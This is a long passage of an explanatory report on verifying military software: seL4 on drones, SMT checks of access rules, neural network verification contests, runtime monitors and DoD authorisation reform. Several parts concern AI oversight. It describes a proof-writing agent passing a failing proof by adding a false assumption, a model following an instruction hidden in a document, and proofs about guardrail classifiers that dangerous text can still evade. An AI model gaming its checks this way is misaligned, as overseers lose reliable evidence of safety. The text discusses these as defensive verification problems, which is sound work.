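*Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) reports an early result from Collins Aerospace, which Rockwell Collins became part of. The company's RapidEdge software lets a group of drones plan a mission together after an operator sets the goal. The team ran this software unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4, and it completed a surveillance mission with several simulated drones. The software ran on a real computer board of the kind used in current deployments. The seL4 version could use only one processor core at that stage, so two of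 the RapidEdge applications ran in the simulator instead.

Cofer lists strong isolation and a smaller target for attackers among the benefits. The kernel controls the virtual machine's single connection to the outside, but mission management, collision avoidance and the autonomous behaviours are all part of the same Linux software, so an attacker who gets into one can probably reach the others. Klein and colleagues point out that running a system in a virtual machine adds no security by itself and is useful mainly because engineers can then divide the system up. The PROVERS team plans to add firewalls, a monitor for unusual behaviour, and a separate partition in which new functions could more quickly receive an authorisation to operate.

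The Little Bird was a research aircraft. A project to retrofit the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone in regular service, will be a more demanding test because engineers presumably have to preserve years of accumulated software and get each change certified.

### Proofs written by language models

Language models can be used to write proofs for security work, even though they make up facts and write faulty code, because the proof checker rejects every invalid step. A model can make a thousand bad attempts without risk and needs only one that passes. The kernel's existing proofs also provide thousands of solved examples.

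Automated proof of seL4's theorems has improved quickly. Earlier systems proved 27% of a selection of them, and by February 2026 a newer system had proved 341 of a set of 660 (51.67%). Proving theorems from a finished project is easier than producing a new proof, because people have already found the right statements and the right order in which to prove them. The 319 theorems that the newer system failed to prove probably include many of the hardest, and a kernel with only half its theorems proved is not verified. In September 2026, coding agents produced a proof of xv6, a small Unix-like kernel that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote for teaching. This goes further than filling in missing proofs for a kernel that people had already verified, though xv6 is far simpler than the systems that armed forces run.

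Models can also draft the specification. *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Tahat, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) describes work on PROVERS that used a standard teaching example, the temperature control of an incubator for newborn babies. A model translated 37 pages of English requirements, tables and figures into more than 40 formal contracts, each of which states what a component may assume and must guarantee. An unaided coding model worked for 33 minutes and took in about 19 million tokens (pieces of words), but did not finish any block of contracts. The system completed all the tasks when it had reusable translation rules, which were extracted from a correct example and refined with feedback from the verifier. In a second experiment, it took under 20 minutes to repair its own code until everything passed verification.

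The evidence is thin because it comes from one small, well-known example. According to the demonstration videos, the successful run also used a newer model than the failed one, so the rules may not be the only reason it succeeded.

A more serious objection is that a proof shows only that the code meets its specification, not that the specification is what anyone wanted. In the incubator, the heater should switch on below the desired temperature band, switch off above it and stay as it is in between. If the model omits the last requirement from the specification, a program that flips the heater on and off every second inside the band will pass. In a military data layer, a model might require a reader's clearance to be high enough but omit the release list. The proof would succeed, and a Dutch officer could open a report meant only for Americans.

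An agent that writes the code, the specification and the proof can also make a failing proof pass by adding an assumption. In the radio example, it only has to assume that `len` is never negative. The checker then accepts the two-case proof, but the enemy's message still overwrites the tablet's memory. The agent may add the assumption without intending harm, because that may be the shortest way to finish its task.

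People make these mistakes too, but a team that spends 18 person-years proving statements about a kernel has a lot of time to notice that one of them is wrong. If a proof takes 20 minutes, a busy programme office may check only whether it passed, much as some offices in GAO's review offered lists of installed controls as evidence of security. That could be worse than having no proof, since false certainty might persuade an official to drop the red-team test.

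When proofs take less work, the specification is also easier to examine. Engineers can plant bugs in the code and check that the proof fails. They can use the checker to show that the assumptions can all hold at once, because contradictory assumptions would allow anything to be proved. They can also prove general properties of the specification, as the seL4 team did with integrity and confidentiality, which would expose many errors in it. None of these checks would catch the assumption about `len`, which is consistent and true of every message from an honest sender, so somebody who knows how radios and enemies behave has to read the list of assumptions. The rule that keeps one officer from both nominating and approving a target would work here as well. An agent could write the code and the proof, but only a person could change the specification or add assumptions.

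## Formal verification of access rules and neural networks

Specialists took years to prove the seL4 kernel correct, but a program can check a set of access rules in a fraction of a second. Access rules contain no loops and manage no memory. They specify only who may do what to which data and under what conditions, so software can translate them directly into a logical formula. People can also say fairly precisely what the rules must never allow. A neural network that recognises vehicles can be written as a much longer formula, but nobody can specify precisely what it should output.

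### Searching for a forbidden grant

Suppose a division writes two rules for its targeting reports. The targeting rule lets a targeting officer read a report if her clearance is at least as high as the report's label. The emergency rule lets any commander read any report during an emergency. Number the levels from 0 for UNCLASSIFIED to 3 for TOP SECRET, and write *c* for the reader's clearance and *l* for the report's label:

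- Targeting rule: role = targeting officer and *c* ≥ *l*
- Emergency rule: role = commander and emergency = yes

The software grants any request that meets either rule. The division requires that nobody read above their clearance, so a forbidden grant is a request that makes this formula true:

(targeting rule or emergency rule) and *c* < *l*.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver either finds values that make such a formula true or proves that none exist. The targeting rule grants a request only if *c* ≥ *l*, which contradicts *c* < *l*, so no such values exist. The emergency rule doesn't mention clearance, so the solver finds a solution: role = commander, emergency = yes, *c* = 1, *l* = 2. This means a commander with a CONFIDENTIAL clearance can read SECRET data. Whoever wrote the rule probably assumed that all commanders hold high clearances.

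The division could add *c* ≥ *l* to the emergency rule. Both cases then end in a contradiction, and the solver finds that no forbidden grant exists for any report or any user, including officers who have not joined yet. The division could instead add a rule denying every request in which *c* < *l*. If a denial always overrides a permission, this rule keeps the requirement true no matter how many permissions administrators add later.

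Either repair also stops a commander from reading a SECRET warning that might save his company. If the division wants him to read it, the requirement was wrong, and somebody has to replace it with a weaker one, such as a rule that even in an emergency, nobody without TOP SECRET clearance can read TOP SECRET reports. The solver can check the access rules against either requirement, but it can't determine which requirement is right.

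### Checking policies at Amazon's scale

Amazon's cloud customers write policies that control who can reach their stored files. A request succeeds only if at least one rule allows it and no rule denies it. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) describes Zelkova, Amazon's tool for translating these policies into formulas. Its basic operation is to compare two policies by looking for a request that one allows and the other does not. A customer can therefore write an upper limit on access as another policy, without learning a new notation.

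In one example, students in a university course may read the exam, and teaching assistants may also read the answers. A careless policy lets everyone read the whole course folder but denies students the answers. Comparing this policy with the intended rules shows that it allows far more access than the staff wanted. Anyone outside the course can read the answers, because the denial covers only students.

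Rules with wildcards, such as one covering every file whose name begins with "report", make these questions extremely hard in the worst case, but real policies are mostly simple. By 2018 Zelkova was answering 99% of questions in under 160 milliseconds and running many millions of times a day.

Cedar, a newer policy language from Amazon, combines roles and attributes. Its designers chose its features to make a solver's answers dependable. If the solver finds no forbidden request that a policy would allow, none exists, and if it finds one, the policy would allow it. According to *Cedar* (2024), no earlier authorisation language had a translation that gave these guarantees and always let the solver reach an answer. In the paper's example, a rule in a to-do list application is rewritten to stop interns creating lists, and the solver finds that an intern called Aaron can no longer fetch the lists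 he already owns. In an army, the same check could warn an administrator that a new rule would cut medics off from casualty records.

The technique has spread beyond Amazon. Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov (2023), in *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification*, describe how their software company uses Z3, a Microsoft solver, to show that no staff account can access customers' data. An army could ask its suppliers for the same proof about their own engineers.

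Stating the requirement is the harder part. Backes, in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, admits that Zelkova's users need enough technical skill to recognise which requirements matter to them and express them formally. To give customers a single button that blocks public access, Amazon needed an exact definition of "public". D'Antoni (2024), in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control*, explains that Amazon settled on access by anyone outside a small set of accounts, networks or users that the policy names. Even then, counting every internet address as a separate party could make a harmless policy look public. "Need to know" would be much harder to define than "public".

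*Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a talk whose presenters built a simplified Zelkova, argues that formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for cloud policies. That may be true for small rule sets. In the earlier example of an army with 960 combinations of echelon, function, clearance and release group, each report has one of four levels and lists the functions, echelons and groups it is meant for. That gives 4 × 2⁸ × 2⁶ × 2⁵ ≈ 2.1 million kinds of report and about 2 billion pairs of reader and report, which an ordinary computer could check one by one in minutes. The argument is weaker when rules also depend on the time, the user's location or patterns in file names. According to Backes and colleagues, Amazon's customers who tried to list every possible request soon found it impractical.

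No public account appears to describe an armed force running such checks on the access rules of a classified battlefield system. The method should transfer easily because the attribute rules the Army wants for NGC2 have much the same form as Amazon's.

### What a proved policy takes for granted

The proof about the division's rules holds for all values of *c* and *l*, but it does not show that those values are correct. Wrong labels therefore do the same damage as before. If an analyst marks a SECRET report UNCLASSIFIED, every targeting officer meets the condition *c* ≥ *l*. If an administrator gives a supplier's technician the role of targeting officer, the technician can read every targeting report up to his clearance. Anyone who can declare an emergency can widen access, so the division must protect that setting as carefully as the rules.

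A missing label can cause Cedar to permit a request it should deny. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error while it evaluates a request. Suppose a report has no label, and the only rule that mentions clearance is the one denying requests in which *c* < *l*. The comparison fails, Cedar ignores the denial, and any rule that permits the request then opens the report. If the clearance condition is part of the permission instead, the same error leads to a refusal. The division should therefore write the condition into both rules, so that a missing label leads to a refusal and the denial still blocks requests that a carelessly added permission would allow. Cedar's validator flags some mistakes in advance, but no validator can detect an incorrect label.

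### One question about every input

A neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a learned number. The most common design, called a ReLU, then outputs the sum *z* if it is positive and zero otherwise, written max(0, *z*). *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the standard form of the verification problem. For a network Φ, a set *X* of inputs and a set *S* of unsafe outputs, the task is to show that Φ(*x*) is outside *S* for every *x* in *X*. Testing usually cannot show this because *X* contains far more inputs than anyone could try.

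Take a network with one input, *x*, between 0.4 and 0.6, and two neurons:

*a* = max(0, 2*x* − 1), *b* = max(0, 1 − 2*x*), output = *a* + *b*.

Suppose the output must never exceed 0.3. Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, computes a range for each quantity in turn. Since 2*x* − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, *a* lies between 0 and 0.2. The same holds for *b*, so the output is at most 0.4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit, because *a* reaches 0.2 only when *x* = 0.6 and *b* only when *x* = 0.4, so they cannot both be 0.2 at once.

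Splitting on the sign of 2*x* − 1 keeps that connection. If 2*x* − 1 is positive or zero, then *b* = 0 and the output is 2*x* − 1, which is at most 0.2. If it is negative, then *a* = 0 and the output is 1 − 2*x*, which is also at most 0.2. The output therefore never exceeds 0.2, which proves that it stays within the limit of 0.3.

Each neuron whose sign is uncertain can double the number of cases that splitting produces, so a network with 300 such neurons could need 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The general problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on all networks, and most experts doubt that one exists.

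Many modern tools postpone the splitting by bounding each neuron's output with straight lines. For *z* between −0.2 and 0.2, max(0, *z*) is at most 0.5*z* + 0.1, so *a* ≤ 0.5(2*x* − 1) + 0.1 and *b* ≤ 0.5(1 − 2*x*) + 0.1. Adding these cancels *x* and gives *a* + *b* ≤ 0.2 without splitting. In a large network the lines fit less well, and a tool then splits only the neurons where a tighter bound would help most.

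### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The study that made the subject well known concerned ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's prototype used 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters (learned numbers). Each network takes five quantities, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five possible advisories on turning. Engineers can write rules about such quantities. For example, when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise that the way is clear.

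*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver for questions like this and claimed to handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. Its main idea was to solve the linear constraints first and split on a neuron only when the solution broke that neuron's max(0, *z*) condition. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018), by the same team, explains that this delay often avoids most of the splits, whereas splitting every neuron in advance makes the search grow exponentially.

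*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the original ACAS Xu checks took days and some never finished. The competition has run every year since 2020 and now gives each tool 116 seconds per check. Three tools settled all 186 checks in 2026, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. A counterexample is an exact situation in which the network breaks a rule, and engineers can replay it to judge whether it matters in flight.

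Across the competition's main track, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 checks. The table gives its results on networks of different kinds.

| Networks | Parameters in each | What the tool had to decide | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Do the advisories obey safety rules? | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Indoor object recognition | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Can a tiny camera movement change the answer? | 93 | 6 | 1 |
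| Traffic sign recognition | 905,000 to 1.7 million | Can small changes to the picture change the answer? | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16, a photo classifier | 138 million | Can changes to one or more pixels change the answer? | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Can a change of 1/255 in every pixel value change the answer? | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a neural network is to verify. VGG16 is about 1,800 times larger than the vision transformers, but the tool settled all of the checks on VGG16 and only 62% of those on the transformers. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, multiply together quantities that all depend on the input, and straight lines approximate such products badly. The transformers in the test were also simplified, with two or three layers, and classified only about 60% of undisturbed pictures correctly,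 according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

Many of the proofs cover a very small region. In the indoor recognition test, they covered camera movements of up to about 0.01 millimetres or rotations of up to 0.00025 degrees. A drone flying at 15 metres a second and filming 30 frames a second moves half a metre between frames, about 50,000 times as far.

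Training can make a network easier to verify but less accurate. One network that sorted small photographs into ten classes was right 84% of the time, and α,β-CROWN could prove that its correct answer would not change on 66% of the pictures when each pixel value might shift by up to 2/255. For a network trained to withstand shifts of 8/255, the two shares fell to 57% and 35%. An army that insisted on provable detectors might therefore get less accurate ones.

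Eight of the 13 tools also gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer in the main track. The winner gave one, and the worst gave 955, partly because of a last-minute bug. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such check for a claimed proof, which stands unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT, which finished tenth and gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer checks. The designers of that test had removed the cases in which a standard attack finds a counterexample, so a false proof there would probably go unnoticed, as Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge.

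The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, gave no wrong answers in the main track. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. This is an encouraging sign that verification could take less work, but giving no wrong answers in a competition does not prove that a tool is correct. Ladner and colleagues want the competition to eventually require every tool to write out its proof so that a separate program can check it, much as a proof assistant does.

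Many of the methods also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds numbers. A proof may therefore not hold for the network on the drone when inputs are very close to a limit. The Patriot's clock error at Dhahran came from rounding too.

### "This is a hostile vehicle"

Engineers could write rules for ACAS Xu because its inputs are quantities they already reason about. An image detector instead receives a grid of brightness values. Specifying that it must report "hostile vehicle" exactly when the picture shows one would require a formula that covers every arrangement of pixels showing a hostile vehicle, including from every angle, in fog, and half hidden by trees. That formula could itself be used in place of the detector.

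The problem is harder for "hostile", because a picture may not contain enough information to decide. Two armies can drive the same model of tank, and an enemy crew may be trying to surrender. Whether the vehicle is a lawful target depends on who is inside, what they are doing and which orders apply.

Researchers therefore prove a substitute, called local robustness, which means that no small change to the pixels of a given picture alters the network's answer. This rules out an attack by someone with access to the image data who makes changes too faint for a person to see. It doesn't cover a repainted vehicle, because paint changes pixel values by far more than 1/255. It also doesn't show that the original answer was right. If the detector classifies a farm trailer as a rocket launcher, a robustness proof shows that it will keep doing so when the picture changes slightly.

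Even this substitute is far from military use. In the competition's object detection test, α,β-CROWN settled 66 of 72 checks, but the test uses a cut-down detector on 52 × 52 pixel images. A high-definition drone video frame has about 770 times as many pixels.

A more ambitious approach uses a second network as part of the specification. In one of the competition's tests, a generator draws road scenes with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the tools try to prove that another network estimates the distance correctly for every scene in a range. This specification describes vehicles more directly than one written in terms of pixels. But the proof covers only scenes that the generator can draw, so it will not cover snow or camouflage nets if the generator's training pictures contained none.

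### Language models are still out of reach

Robustness proofs for images rely on the fact that a pixel can change by a tiny amount, such as 1/255 of its range. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) points out that text has no equivalent. There is no such small step from "attack" towards "withdraw", and adding "not" can reverse an order.

Testing a language model on every possible input is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of just 20 pieces. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a verifier that can only run the model, without using its internal structure, may have to try them all in the worst case. The alternative is to restrict the inputs to a set with a compact description, such as supply requests that follow a fixed form. An assistant that answers free-form questions about captured documents has no such restriction.

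Recent proofs therefore cover small parts of a model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proved bounds on attention, the calculation that decides how much weight each word gives to other words, in individual early layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The main tests used five samples of text. Bounds on one layer's attention do not limit what the whole model writes.

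Other proofs cover only a small classifier attached to a large model. One competition test uses two networks of about 4,000 parameters that sort sentences, for example to recognise requests for medical advice. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof begins after that step. The best tools settled all 1,080 checks, finding counterexamples in 662. *Beyond Red-Teaming* likewise proves properties of only the final layer of a "guardrail" classifier, which screens text for harmful content. The proof about the classifier can therefore hold even when the large model places a dangerous sentence among the harmless ones and the sentence gets through.

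A weaker aim is to estimate how often a model fails. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) develops bounds on the probability of rare unsafe outputs. In the simplest version of the idea, if 10,000 prompts drawn at random produce no unsafe answer, the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Such a bound is useful against accidents, but it does not cover an enemy who deliberately searches for the prompts that cause failures.

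An agent's actions are easier to verify than a model's text. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes monitors that check an agent's actions against formal rules while it runs, adding only milliseconds of delay per rule. The survey lists translating plain-language requirements into such rules as an unsolved problem.

### A small monitor that can overrule the model

If nobody can prove a model safe, engineers can instead prove the safety of a smaller component that limits what the model can do. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. A complex controller, which may contain a neural network, normally runs the vehicle. A simple backup controller and a monitor, both small enough to verify, run alongside it. When the vehicle nears the edge of its safe region, the monitor switches control to the backup.

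The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. If a drone flies at 20 metres a second towards a boundary it must not cross, and can brake at 4 metres a second squared, it needs 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. A half-second delay before braking adds 10 metres, and allowing for error in the position reading adds 5 more. The monitor should therefore hand over control at least 65 metres from the boundary. The proof needs only basic physics and applies whatever the neural network does, even if an enemy has tampered with it.

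The proof still depends on its assumptions. If a tailwind halves the braking, the drone needs 115 metres to stop, and a monitor set to 65 metres will let it cross the boundary. If an enemy transmits false satellite signals that shift the drone's measured position by a kilometre, the monitor will enforce the boundary in the wrong place. A more cautious margin makes the backup take over more often, which uses fuel and flight time and stops the drone doing useful work near the boundary.

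Passenger aircraft have used this principle for years. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 has a complex controller and a simpler one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design. The geofence on DARPA's Little Bird helicopter worked similarly during the 2017 flight test, when it overrode a route requested by compromised camera software.

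Verifying the backup can be difficult, because the best backup may also be a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces verification of the backup with checks during flight. In outline, the monitor accepts a new command only if the backup can supply a plan that would bring the aircraft to safety afterwards. If it cannot, the aircraft follows the last plan that passed the check. In a case study with groups of F-16s, neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions. This was a computer study, not a flight test, so the guarantee depends on how accurately its model describes the aircraft's motion.

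Running several copies of the same model is a poor substitute for a separate monitor. *GURU* notes, from experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, that identical copies share the same software faults. Three copies of a detector, for example, would all misclassify the same trailer as a launcher.

A monitor could restrict targeting software too. It could block any strike outside the assigned area or within a set distance of a listed school or hospital, and require approvals from two different people. Designers can write these conditions as formulas, and the monitor would enforce them even if the detector were wrong or a language model had followed an instruction hidden in a document. The monitor could not check that the target is hostile, and the distance rule would not protect a school missing from the list.

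The design also needs a safe action to fall back on. A drone can hover or turn back, and for most targeting software the safe action is not to fire. An air defence battery has no action that is always safe, because holding fire can also kill people. At Dhahran the Patriot did not fire, and 28 soldiers died. A monitor that blocks every doubtful launch would protect friendly aircraft but leave people on the ground exposed to incoming missiles, and the choice between these risks has to be made before anyone can write the specification.

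## Keeping the protections valid on large, changing and classified systems

A commander needs to know whether the whole system is fit to use, which a proof about one small monitor does not establish. Someone has to assess all of it, including the parts nobody can prove anything about, and that assessment has to stay valid while suppliers keep changing the software.

### Five steps to an authorisation

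The US armed forces make this judgement through the Risk Management Framework, a procedure that NIST designed and Department of Defense Instruction 8510.01 applies to military systems. The procedure ends in the authorisation to operate. Suppose a supplier offers the Army a map application that shows enemy positions.

1. Categorise the system. The programme office rates the harm that would follow from a leak, from a wrongful change and from an outage, each as low, moderate or high. It might rate wrongful change as high, because a false position could draw fire onto civilians, and an outage as moderate, because the staff also has paper maps.
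2. Choose the controls. The ratings select a starting list from NIST's catalogue, which for a civilian system rated high runs to about 370 items. The office removes what does not apply, adds what the mission needs, and notes which controls the hosting platform already supplies.
3. Assess them. An assessor who did not build the application tests whether the controls work and reports those that fail. Each failure goes on a dated list of repairs.
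4. Accept the risk. An authorising official reads the report and grants the authorisation, grants it with conditions, allows testing only, or refuses. By granting it, the official accepts the remaining risk on the Department's behalf, which is a weaker statement than calling the system secure.
5. Monitor the system until it retires or the authorisation expires, usually after three years at most.

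Chiulli had this job when he wrote his 2025 memo on the NGC2 prototype. Rachel Bondi, a technology chief at the Navy's information warfare command, compares the process to inspecting a building to see whether it is "up to code". In Federal News Network's *NAVWAR cyber directorate's mission to secure, survive, comply* (2026), she calls much of it "check the box" work.

A three-year authorisation becomes less reliable as the software changes. A supplier that ships weekly delivers 156 releases in that time, and the assessor examined only one of them. If each release has an independent 1% chance of introducing a serious flaw, the chance of at least one such flaw is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁶, or about 79%. An application that never changes also becomes less safe, because researchers and enemies keep finding flaws in the components it uses.

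Repeating the assessment for each release would take too many people. Forty applications that each ship weekly produce 2,080 releases a year. If each release took two days to assess, the Army would need about 19 full-time assessors, all cleared for the data.

### Approving the production line

Under continuous authorisation, an official approves the process that produces releases rather than approving each release. The official examines the team, the monitoring and the pipeline, which is the automated sequence that builds, tests and installs the code. Every release that passes the pipeline's checks can then go into use. Under guidance from the Department's chief information officer, the aim is to field software on demand, perhaps within hours or days. The formal minimum is much slower, since the Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition* requires programmes on the Department's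 software pathway to release at least once a year. The Army set its own criteria for adopting continuous authorisation in *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (2024).

The release pipeline becomes the best target, because an attacker who controls it can send software marked as approved to every unit. The test suite also becomes the security standard in practice. If nobody has written a test that logs in as a supply clerk and tries to open an informant's report, a release that shows the clerk everything will pass.

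In September 2025 the Department of Defense announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, saying the old framework relied on static checklists and "snapshot in time" assessments. The construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations. Automated monitoring starts when a system goes into service, and dashboards show its condition in real time. The construct's ten principles include automation, reuse of one assessment across several systems, and a focus on the most important controls. Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* (2025) presented it as a successor to the old system, but the change has been slower than the announcement suggested. Six weeks after the announcement, CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), an official list of rules, still included the old framework's Instruction 8510.01. In February 2026 Federal News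 Network reported that the Department had not yet released its update to the framework.

The Software Fast Track covers commercial products. Katie Arrington, then the Department's acting chief information officer, started it with a memo on 24 April 2025, according to the Department of Defense's *Software Fast Track Initiative*. Carpenter (2025), in *Software Fast Track Initiative*, describes a process in which a supplier submits evidence about its product, an independent assessor checks the evidence, the Department approves the product, and automatic monitoring follows. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans to Release Final SWFT Framework in July* expected the final version in the summer of 2025. The Department was still reviewing industry's responses that December, when it published a summary of them. By then, the scheme was changing from a 90-day sprint into a permanent arrangement, according to GovCIO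 Media & Research's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization*.

The most binding change so far is the Department's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since 8 September. All software on the Department's networks must come with machine-readable evidence of what it contains, how it was built and how secure it is. Authorising officials must accept such evidence from one another to avoid repeating assessments. They must still issue and maintain authorisations to operate, for example for subscription software. Programmes must also still hold periodic cyber tests run by independent government testers, which automation cannot replace.

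It excludes software paid for from research and prototype budgets until that software enters acquisition or operational use. So whether it would have covered the 2025 NGC2 prototype depends on which budget paid for the prototype and whether soldiers firing live howitzers with it counted as operational use.

### The argument over speed

Bryon Kroger, whose company Rise8 helps defence programmes ship software, argues for releasing updates quickly in *Continuous delivery, continuous advantage* (2026). He reasons that if the version in use has 100 known flaws and a new one has 90, refusing the new one as "not secure enough" keeps soldiers on the worse version. He has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but simple arithmetic supports much of it.

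If researchers find 12 flaws a year in an application's components and each repair takes 180 days to reach soldiers, the application has about 6 known, unrepaired flaws on an average day (12 × 180 / 365). If repairs take a week, it has about 0.2. Weekly releases would have to introduce many new flaws to cancel that gain.

The calculation treats all flaws as alike, though, and a count of 90 can include one flaw that matters more than the other 99 did. It also assumes that a repair ends the harm, but a patch cannot recall an informant's name that has already leaked. Speed is therefore a good policy for ordinary flaws in components, but not for the rules that decide who sees what. The NGC2 prototype's missing access control was a fault in such rules, and Chiulli blamed the prototype's state on a rush to add features.

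Arrington spent 2025 attacking slow approvals and static authorisations, but she opposed loosening the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the separate standard for contractors' own networks. CMMC protects sensitive but unclassified material that suppliers hold, such as design documents and source code. On 13 July 2026 the Department halted the programme's next phase, which would have required outside certification, and kept self-assessment during a 60-day review (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day 'reform' review*). In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Arrington replied that this was the wrong time to relax the standard. By late October the task force had set out short- and medium-term steps for the programme (Federal News Network, 2026, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*).

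The Department asks for independent assessors of products but has suspended the requirement for independent assessors of the companies that make them. The suspension looks like a mistake, because self-assessment makes it easier for a company to submit a list of installed controls without test results, like the one an agency gave GAO in 2018.

Fast approval also depends on fast detection. A July 2026 memo, described in *DOW CIO Issues Memo on Cybersecurity Service Provider Certification Requirements* (Edwards, 2026), gives the organisations that monitor the Department's networks at most 72 hours to triage an incident and 24 hours to report it to Cyber Command. The median AI attack on AISI's hardened test network took 15.4 hours. That network had no defenders, so the comparison is rough, but a team that took all the time allowed could begin its response long after such an attack had ended.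 Bondi proposes judging defences by how quickly operators notice an enemy, remove him and return to normal, which would be far more informative than counting controls.

### Dozens of applications from many suppliers

If 40 NGC2 applications could all exchange data with one another, there would be 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 connections to secure, and the next application would add 40 more. A common data layer reduces this to one connection per application. But with 200 kinds of record and three operations (read, change and delete), 40 applications still need 24,000 decisions about what each may do. Rules based on attributes reduce the number of decisions, and a solver can check the rules in less than a second, so the permissions are manageable.

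The number of behaviour tests needed grows rapidly with the number of applications and versions. Applications can affect one another through shared data even when they have no direct connection. For example, one may write a position in the wrong format, causing another to plot it in the wrong place. Units in the field also update at different times. With 40 applications and three versions of each in use, there are 3⁴⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ possible combinations, too many to test. The practical solution is to test and release the applications as a fixed set and have the data layer reject older versions, but one late supplier can then delay fixes for all the applications.

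Three automatic checks help with the quantity. Each finds a different kind of fault.

A software bill of materials is an inventory of the components inside a program, with their versions. When somebody discovers a flaw in a common component, the Army can search the inventories and learn within minutes which applications contain it. In December 2021, organisations spent weeks searching their systems for Log4j, a widely used logging component, after a severe flaw was found in it. Forty applications with 500 components each produce 20,000 inventory entries, or about a million a year with weekly releases. Companies told the Department that the volume was unmanageable without automation, according to GovCIO Media & Research, and the Department has looked at setting up a clearing house for the data. The Army can use an inventory to find known flaws in listed components, but not undiscovered flaws,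 mistakes in the supplier's own code, or a platform whose owners never set the permissions.

A signed build protects software on its way from the supplier to the tablet. The pipeline computes a hash of the finished program and signs it, and the tablet refuses any program without a valid signature. The Department's instruction also requires a verifiable history of where the software came from and how the pipeline built it. A signature exposes a change made after signing, but in the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted their code during the build, before the company signed the product and sent it to customers. One defence is a reproducible build, in which two separate machines compile the same source code and compare the results bit by bit, so an intruder has to corrupt both. The instruction lists support for such builds among the things to look for in outside components.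 Anderson's hidden trap door would still pass this check if the developer wrote it into the source code.

Scanners read code for patterns that resemble known mistakes, or feed a running program malformed input until it fails. They work well on errors such as buffer overflows but cannot recognise missing access control unless a tester supplies the access rule. They also struggle when a supplier delivers only compiled code. The Army built Dyadikos for that case. It uses machine learning to look for signs of malicious code and takes minutes where manual analysis could take weeks. *CECOM ASIC hosts Summer 2026 System Security Engineering Forum* (Hochenberg, 2026) gives no figures for how much Dyadikos misses, and the tool's developers describe it as a way to sort files for human review.

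Reusing security assessments saves labour but spreads any errors in them. The Army's *Army Information Systems Software Assurance Policy* (2025) directs system owners to use existing third-party assessments as far as possible, provided that the test plan is detailed enough to show what the assessor covered. If twelve programmes rely on one assessment of a shared component, they avoid eleven further assessments, but all twelve inherit anything the assessor overlooked. Reading the test plan guards against this, but a hurried programme office will be tempted to skip it.

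AI-written code adds to the amount of code that needs checking. The September instruction treats it as "unverified input", and *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that matter for security or safety. Those functions include the access rules, the log and the monitor. Reviewers will have difficulty keeping up, since a model can write more code in an hour than a person can read carefully in a week.

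### When the weights change

Replacing a model may change the software's output on any input, even when the new file has the same name, size and connections as the old one and passes every scan. Only some of the evidence collected for the old model remains valid.

| Evidence about the old system | After new weights arrive |
|---|---|
| Proof that the kernel isolates the model's partition | Still valid if the kernel and its configuration are unchanged, because it never depended on what runs inside |
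| Solver's result that no rule allows a forbidden read | Still valid, unless the new model needs new permissions or tools |
| Proof that a drone's monitor stops it at a boundary | Still valid, because it held for any output of the model |
| Accuracy on the test pictures | Gone |
| Match between confidence scores and actual accuracy | Gone, so a score of 0.87 may now mean something else |
| Proof that small pixel changes do not alter an answer | Gone, because it concerned the old numbers |
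| Red-team results | Gone as reassurance, though the attacks are worth repeating |

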